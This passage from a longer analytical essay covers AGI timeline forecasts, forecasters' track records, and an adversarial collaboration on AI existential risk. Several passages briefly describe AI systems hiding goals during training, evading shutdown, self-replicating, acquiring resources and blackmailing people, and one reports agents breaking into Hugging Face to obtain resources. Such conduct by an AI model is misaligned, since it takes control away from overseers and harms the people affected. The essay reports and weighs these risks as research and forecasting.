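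### From a trend to a spread of years

Someone unsure about the doubling time and the finishing line can calculate a date for every combination. The three doubling times in the table above and three finishing lines (a working month, a working year of 2,000 hours, and ten working years) give nine combinations. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, reaching the finishing line takes about 10, 14, 20, 24, 28, 30, 41, 49 or 72 months. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median date is August 2028.

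The median doesn't show how widely the dates vary. Three of the nine cases give a date by the end of 2027, and two give a date after 2029. The dates also extend further after the median than before it, with the earliest 18 months before and the latest 44 months after. This happens because the number of doublings is multiplied by the time each one takes, so extra doublings add more time when each one is slow. Forecasting models do much the same calculation with thousands of random draws from continuous ranges.

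The AI Futures Project gives another reason for the long right-hand tail. In its projections, growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers slows later on, which spreads the remaining probability over more years. Evidence against an early date can therefore make a forecaster less certain of the date.

A model also can't account for every way it might be wrong. The model's output was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, the group's third forecaster, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His median is therefore before 2030, but he leaves a 20% chance that an Automated Coder arrives after 2034 or never.

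Two people could share a median of 2035 and still need different plans if one gives a 5% chance of arrival by 2028 and the other gives 25%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that nothing decisive can happen in 2027, and also if it fails when events take longer.

### What current forecasts are about

Forecasts of "AGI" now differ by decades, partly because they concern different events.

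| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", an easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI, on tests that include robotics | October 2032 |
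| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

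Kokotajlo's figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved it earlier, from late 2029. The group's dates are the earliest partly because an Automated Coder only has to write software. The group has said since August that its forecasts assume nobody slows development, so they don't apply if governments step in.

The Metaculus question about the first general AI requires robotic skills, so an AI could do remote office work or help with research and still not qualify, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out. But the question doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could also qualify without being able to do most remote jobs. Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI, which may affect the dates they forecast.

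The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher standard. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100. The date forecasts assume that this happens. Their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all of these views would put the overall chance at 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

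The panelists were also forecasting their colleagues' agreement, which could come years after the system itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes a related problem in an earlier round of the same panel. Panelists in that round estimated what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios, and the institute first reported their answers as probabilities. But a person who expects 30% of colleagues to choose a scenario hasn't said how likely the scenario is. Panelists gave probabilities for the 2026 question, so this error doesn't affect the 80% figure.

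The last two rows of the table come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the analysis of the latest round included 1,580 researchers and that the response rate was 10%. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results appeared in September 2026.

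### Definitions and beliefs

In the AI Impacts survey, the researchers' date for when every occupation could be automated is 56 years later than their date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet machines that can do every task should also make it possible to automate every occupation. Delays in adoption shouldn't explain the gap, since the definition in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* includes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Because the experts' date moves by half a century when the question changes, it is weak support for any particular year.

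A looser definition of AGI can put its arrival in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said AGI already exists, while 52% said reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but disagreement this wide suggests that some respondents had different systems in mind even after reading the same definition.

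Differences of belief are easier to find when people answer a question too precise to interpret differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, so these groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

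The experts' median forecasts also imply that the trend will slow sharply in 2027, which few of them may have noticed. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours at the start of the survey, and their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings, so their median date of 2030 for reaching eight hours implies nearly three years per doubling. The two medians could come from different people, but anyone who gave both answers expected this slowdown and should be able to say why.

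People also disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees broadly agreed that agents would improve at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they may also have chosen their jobs because they already expected rapid progress.

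People can agree about test scores and still disagree about dates. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI much later. Erdil expects this more because he doubts what benchmarks show about progress toward AGI than because he expects slower progress on them. A new high score would therefore do little to settle their disagreement, but data on real work might.

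### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the probabilities participants gave.

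| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did worse. However, the same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air to grow much faster than it did.

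Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

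Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers, predicted that year's results. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
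| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

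The median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the benchmarks. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, though flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the error. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. On Cybench, Epoch AI suspects that forecasters relied on how hard the benchmark seemed when they could have extended the trend in its scores.

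Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that applying the growth rates people were using to the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion. The forecasters predicted benchmarks fairly well but greatly underestimated how much customers would pay, even though benchmarks are often said to run ahead of AI's usefulness.

Some forecasts have been too fast. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. *AI 2027* is a more useful test because its predictions are detailed enough to check. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the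 scenario's pace. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by the middle of 2026.

That assessment may already need revising. Mowshowitz reads METR's November finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Naam, by contrast, calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks by more than a hundredfold. Whether *AI 2027* was too fast depends on whether we measure the pace of model improvement or the work agents can reliably finish.

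### Correcting for the record

For test scores a year or two ahead, the record supports starting from the current trend and departing from it only for a specific reason. A feeling that the test is hard isn't enough, as Cybench showed. The record also supports using the median of many forecasts rather than a favourite individual's, and giving rapid progress a probability of more than a few per cent when the trend already points to it.

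Someone who extrapolates from benchmarks to real work should widen the range of dates on both sides rather than move every AGI date earlier. Four related surprises can't show how many years to subtract, and they concern tests whose results are easy to check. Forecasts about wider effects have missed in both directions, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. Lifland made a similar adjustment to an earlier model's prediction of a superhuman coder in December 2028. He put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model, and he now thinks his later date looks more accurate.

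It may be reasonable to shift the dates from surveys of researchers slightly earlier. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If estimates keep moving in the same direction, people could have anticipated some of the movement. But the largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT surprised almost everyone, and one surprise doesn't show that the next will also move the dates earlier. A reader should also check how old a forecast is before adjusting it, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, still treated 2047 as the latest survey result.

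Forecasters' past accuracy is little help in choosing between early and late dates for AGI. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later. The 2022 tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, but the question is still open.

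## How to get from a date to a degree of danger

People who agree that powerful AI is coming can still disagree greatly about how dangerous it will be. Rosenberg and colleagues studied such a disagreement in April and May 2023, reported the results in 2024, and published them in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Their study supplied the formula for the value of information, but its main purpose was to find out why thoughtful people still estimate the risk so differently after hearing each other's arguments.

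### Agreement about arrival, disagreement about danger

The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

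Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and proposed questions that might change each other's minds. Every two weeks each sceptic had a call with a concerned participant in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
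|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

"Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. "Existential catastrophe" here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

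If we ignore catastrophes that happen without powerful AI, then

chance of catastrophe = chance that powerful AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Dividing the final estimates by the chance of arrival gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. This is only a rough guide, because the medians may come from different people. On these figures, a sceptic who became certain that powerful AI would arrive this century would raise their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Almost all of the 170-fold difference between the groups comes from what they expect to happen after it arrives.

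Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the difference. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group would. The groups were also chosen to be extreme. In the larger 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a large gap but much smaller than this one.

A low estimate doesn't always mean a lack of concern. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity deserves the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone who accepts the sceptics' figure of 0.12% could still think the risk deserves serious work, because 0.12% of eight billion lives is about ten million.

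### Four disagreements that multiply

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the gap to four disagreements.

1. **How soon AI will far exceed people in everything that matters.** The sceptics expect a "long tail" of important tasks that still need humans, as happened with self-driving cars, and they expect robotics to lag behind reasoning. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, for example because it costs too much. The concerned group gave this 4%. They think human-level AI would speed up further research, and that it could act in the physical world by paying, persuading or blackmailing people.
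2. **Whether it will acquire dangerous goals.** The sceptics say that very few of the goals an AI could have would require getting rid of humanity, and that training on human data should pass on human values. The concerned participants reply that an AI needn't hate anyone, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to interfere. An AI could also behave well in training and pursue something else in a new situation.
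3. **How hard it is to kill everyone.** People live in many remote places, and a few survivors would be enough to prevent extinction. But this explains only part of the gap, since the groups were still 32-fold apart on whether AI would kill 60% of people.
4. **How well society will respond.** The sceptics expect people to notice early harm and act on it. The concerned group expects competition to make developers careless. Three of its members did lower their estimates during the study because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4.

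Moderate differences on each of these can change the result enormously. In the table below, only the sceptic's 15% for dangerous goals comes from a participant, who gave it as the chance that a sentient AI would seek extinction. The other numbers are invented for illustration, and each applies only if the steps above it have happened.

| Step, given powerful AI this century | Sceptic | Concerned |
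|---|---|---|
| AI far exceeds people in all relevant ways by 2100 | 30% | 80% |
| It acquires goals that lead it to eliminate people | 15% | 70% |
| It is able to do so | 15% | 70% |
| Society fails to stop it | 20% | 60% |
| Result | 0.14% | 24% |

These two people differ by less than a factor of five in every row, yet their results differ by a factor of about 170. They would do better to argue about one row at a time than about the result, because evidence about one row may not change their estimates in the others.

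The calculation also depends on whether extinction or survival is assumed to require a long series of events. Many sceptics argued that a long series of things must go wrong for humanity to die out. One concerned participant called this "default-success" reasoning and contrasted it with "default-failure" reasoning, in which a long series of things must go right for humanity to survive. If the series has five steps, each with a 60% chance, the probability of extinction is about 8% under default-success reasoning and about 92% under default-failure reasoning.

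The steps may also be linked. An AI clever enough to hide its goals would probably also be better at defeating attempts to stop it, so someone who multiplies the probabilities as if the steps were independent will underestimate the overall risk. A forecaster can reduce this error by estimating how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, as in the table.

### How far to trust a long argument

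The two groups also differed in how much weight they gave to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics usually wanted a real demonstration and started by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of other species, such as the large mammals of most continents.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this difference means. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to offer a theory, while their opponents can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. On this view, the concerned group argues at length because its position requires it, and the length reveals little about how its members usually think. Another reader accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long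 arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader added that an argument's failure to persuade people selected for accurate forecasting is strong evidence against it. A third asked whether the concerned participants trust such arguments on other subjects, since otherwise they might be making an exception for a belief they are attached to.

Long arguments have a poor record, which is a good reason to discount this one, but not almost to zero. The sceptics' case also has several steps, including slow adoption, harmless goals and a competent response from society. Past survival is also weak evidence about a kind of system that has never existed.

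### Which arrival matters, and over what period

The arrival of powerful AI, as the study defines it, may not be the event to worry about. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants didn't regard such a change as bad. The two groups therefore differ by about 400 years on when AI will displace humans, even though they agree on when powerful AI will arrive. A forecaster who gives only a date for "AGI" hasn't said which of these two events it resembles.

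The groups came much closer to agreeing on a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. The set includes extinction caused by AI or by people using it, the population halving, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| When at least one of these happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
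| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. The two groups expect similar amounts of trouble overall, but the concerned group expects most of it this century and the sceptics expect most of it later. Much of the convergence comes from the wider definition, which narrows the gap to less than fivefold even before 2100, and the rest comes from the longer period. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, so the 30% and 40% are better evidence of what these people believe than of what will happen.

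Even clear evidence that very powerful AI had arrived might not settle how dangerous it was. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that global output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of existential risk, eight said it would lower their estimate and four said it would make no difference. Some thought the growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought AI that useful would soon be dangerous.

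### Would the answer bring two people together?

A question can be informative to each of two people and still leave them disagreeing as much as before. *Value of discrimination* measures how much the answer is likely to change their disagreement. It is positive if they can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and negative if they can expect to disagree more.

The best shared question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves without help, can acquire resources, and can avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. For 49 of those pairs, this question or a shorter version of it was the most unifying of those that resolve by 2030.

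They work through the calculation for a typical pair. Blake, a sceptic, puts existential risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who is concerned, puts it at 22.9%, so the gap is 22.7 percentage points. (Both names are aliases.)

1. Blake thinks a yes has a 15% chance, and Yael thinks it has a 31.5% chance. The method combines these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%.
2. After a yes, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, a gap of about 30.3 points.
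3. After a no, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%, a gap of 19.2 points.
4. Weighting the two gaps by 22.2% and 77.8% gives about 21.7 points, or one point less than today.

Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, a 5.35% reduction. The difference seems to arise because their score measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and they then apply the percentage to the gap in points. By either calculation, the best question they found would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

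This small convergence depends on the answer probably being no. A no would reassure Yael, while a yes would worry her further and leave Blake almost unmoved. If her 31.5% is the right chance of a yes, the expected gap is the same as today's, because her estimates after a yes and after a no must average out to her present one. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but thought a yes only 1% likely.

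The events of 2026 make a yes look more likely than that. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together to obtain resources, which bears directly on the second ability. But the break-in doesn't by itself show that a model could set up copies of itself and keep them running despite attempts to shut them down. The question also requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things.

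Even a clear yes might not settle much. One sceptic in the study objected that the abilities might be weak, that the question doesn't require an AI to use them, and that a yes would lead people to improve their safeguards. Some concerned participants also thought a yes would be partly reassuring, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

The question most likely to increase the groups' disagreement was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of existential risk had halved. For the typical pair, the answer would increase it by about 10%. The concerned participant's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% after a yes and rise to almost 34% after a no, while the sceptic's wouldn't change. Paul Christiano and Nate Soares are two of the five, and neither sounds less worried in 2026. If that doesn't change,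 a yes would require all of the other three to halve their estimates.

### Accuracy doesn't show whom to trust

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared each participant's accuracy on the tournament questions that already had answers with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the better forecasters did not clearly lean toward higher or lower estimates of long-range risk.

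Accuracy may still matter to long-range judgement. The questions ranged from nuclear weapons to the price of hydrogen, and someone could predict those well without understanding AI. Specialists were better at predicting AI test scores, but overall, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were nearly equally accurate, so accuracy barely distinguished the two groups.

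A reader therefore can't choose between 0.12% and 20% by looking up who has the better record. Many more questions will have answers in 2030, but even then someone who had correctly predicted seven years of AI progress could be wrong about how that progress would affect humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much such a record should count in favor of a forecast for 2100.

### Catastrophe without a date for AGI

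An arrival date matters less still if AI could destroy civilisation before becoming generally intelligent. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, a superintelligence abruptly ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the *accumulative* route, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society over a long period, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

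The two routes differ in how harm spreads. On the decisive route, a superintelligence can reach every important system, and each success gives it more power to pursue the same goal. On the accumulative route, local failures affect one another without any single AI controlling everything. For example, fraud can weaken trust in banks, and the resulting economic trouble can make people easier to manipulate. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

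Her main example is set in 2035. AI-generated fakes have made it nearly impossible to know what is real, and criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Trading algorithms amplify market crashes, and people have lost trust in institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. None of this requires AGI, so someone watching only for AGI could miss the danger.

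Participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed less about harm of this kind. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% for the concerned group. This fits Kasirzadeh's claim that the accumulative view can reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about the harm AI already does.

It is much easier to see how such a society could collapse than why it could never recover. People have rebuilt economies wrecked by wars and depressions. To meet Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, a collapse would have to keep world output below $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of its present level, or the population below one million, for a million years. Kasirzadeh's looser definition, an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, still requires a reason why recovery fails. The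 sceptics' objection to long chains of events also applies here, perhaps more strongly, because several separate systems have to fail together.

Kasirzadeh leaves it to later work to determine where the critical thresholds lie and which signals would show that society was approaching one. Until that is done, the accumulative route is a good reason to monitor and repair weak infrastructure and institutions, but it does not establish a level at which to raise the alarm.

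### When most of the uncertainty is ignorance

A single percentage can hide how little its author knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Three questions about the next roll then have different answers.

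- How strong is the evidence for a star? Only one side in six definitely has one, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
- How plausible is a star? Only two sides definitely lack one, so the answer is 4/6. This is *Plausibility*, or what remains after removing the evidence against.

The difference between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from ignorance about the hidden sides. Once someone has seen all six, the three answers are the same. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is of this kind. For instance, researchers may measure how often a model keeps up a deception in a test without knowing when it would deceive people elsewhere or how society would react.

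Lohn asks experts to split their judgement into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and what they don't know. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence on both sides. He uses the starting estimates from the adversarial collaboration to show how two groups could agree about part of the case.

| Possible reading | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability | Plausibility |
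|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On this reading, the groups find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much remains unknown. But nobody asked the participants for the numbers behind this reading, and many other combinations would give the same probabilities. Lohn thinks the two groups probably did differ about the evidence for catastrophe, given the arguments they made.

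He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help show what research might settle a disagreement. People who disagree about the evidence against catastrophe can examine the safeguards, but if they disagree about how much is unknown, arguing further over the existing evidence may achieve little.

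Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility can't be read as the lower and upper limits of a probability when experts conflict. The method's result also depends on how an analyst interprets and combines the experts' answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each judgement as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the analyst treats it as evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief is about 4% under one standard rule for combining them and 3% under another.

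A high Plausibility is also easy to obtain, because almost any unstudied disaster has one. It can justify looking for evidence, but by itself it can't justify an expensive response. Someone deciding how much to spend still has to judge where the danger lies between Belief and Plausibility. Experts have also had less practice estimating these two values than probabilities.

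## How to decide when preparation should start

Waiting for a warning before preparing is safe only if the time between the warning and the harm is at least as long as preparation takes.

Nobody knows how long it would take to prepare for existential risk from AI, or how much time a warning would leave. A person deciding when to start therefore has to consider how likely the warning is to come too late and how bad the consequences of starting late would be.

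### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The danger is more than five years away, and preparation takes five years. There is a 60% chance of less warning than that, and preparation that finishes in time removes a tenth of the risk. Someone who starts now will finish in time, while someone who waits for the warning has only a 40% chance of doing so. The advantage of starting now is

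0.6 × 0.1 × the risk

For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, that is 0.06% of what is at stake, and for someone who puts it at 20%, it is 1.2%.

If both people value the loss at ten years of world output, or about $1,000 trillion, starting now is worth $600 billion to the first and $12 trillion to the second. The table shows which packages each would pay for, assuming every package removes a tenth of the risk.

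| Package | Extra cost of starting now | At 1% risk | At 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, government expertise and incident reporting | $50 billion | Buy | Buy |
| Slower development that costs 1% of world output for three years | $3 trillion | Refuse | Buy |
| A halt that costs 4% of world output for five years | $20 trillion | Refuse | Refuse |

The two people's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 20, but they disagree only about whether to fund packages that cost between $600 billion and $12 trillion. Weaker measures justify less spending. A measure that removes a thousandth of the risk is worth $6 billion to the first person and $120 billion to the second, so both should still pay $1 billion for it. Counting future generations would make the loss far greater and raise the most that each person should pay.

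The example assumes that late preparation removes no risk. If late work removed half as much risk as timely work, the benefit of starting now rather than waiting would be half as large. The example also assumes that work done now is as effective as work done after the warning. If early work is less than 40% as effective, waiting is better, even though the warning will probably come too late.

### Why later work can be worth more

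Early work may well fall short of that 40%, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

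However, he also describes four kinds of work that gain from an early start:

- *Course setting* means finding out that an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. The earlier this happens, the less effort is wasted.
- *Self-improvement* includes training people and making organisations more efficient, since they can use the gains for longer.
- *Growth* means work that attracts more workers or money. Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
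- *Serial depth* matters when one stage has to finish before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra people can't do much to speed up such work.

Ord suggests that early work on growth or course setting could be ten times as valuable as the same work later. He is least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most. His numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the kind of work matters more than when preparation begins. Money, influence and trained people are useful whatever the danger turns out to be, so he would build those up first and leave most specialised research until later. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether the risk is credible or draws other researchers into the field.

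In 2014, Ord relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. His median date for AI that transforms the world is now 2038, 12 years away. By his own reasoning, much of the specialised research he was willing to postpone should start now.

Laws can be shortsighted too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give two examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A law that labels all uses of AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk" treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that decides whom to hire. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions gives companies little reason to develop better forms of partial oversight.

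The economist Joshua Gans makes a related case for acting after harm occurs. In his model, tools such as legal liability work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability lets regulators respond to harm they have seen. But it deters a company only if someone survives to sue and the company can afford to pay, so it is much less useful against an existential catastrophe.

### Losses that cannot be undone

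*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Another invented example shows when it favours caution. If a new technology is safe, it brings a benefit of 10 a year for two years. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it causes a permanent loss of 300.

1. Using it at once is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300, or 4.
2. Testing it for a year, and using it in the second year only if it is safe, is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5.

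Testing is better, even though immediate use would be worthwhile on average. If people could repair the damage at a cost of 20, immediate use would be worth 18 and they should go ahead. The case for delay also depends on learning something in the meantime, so a year of testing won't help if only widespread use can reveal the danger.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) build a fuller model of this kind in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Many sectors of the economy choose when to adopt a technology that raises productivity but may be open to dangerous misuse. Society learns about the danger over time, but a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to give it up once the danger becomes clear. The best adoption path is gradual and typically speeds up over time. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress makes slower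 adoption optimal, because the technology can then do more harm.

Companies in the model adopt AI too quickly when they don't bear all the costs of the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. The conclusion is tentative and depends on the assumption that more productive AI does more harm. Without that assumption, this reason to slow down would disappear.

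Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers extinction directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Society chooses when to stop using it. It should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 10. Jones takes the left-hand side to be about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption.

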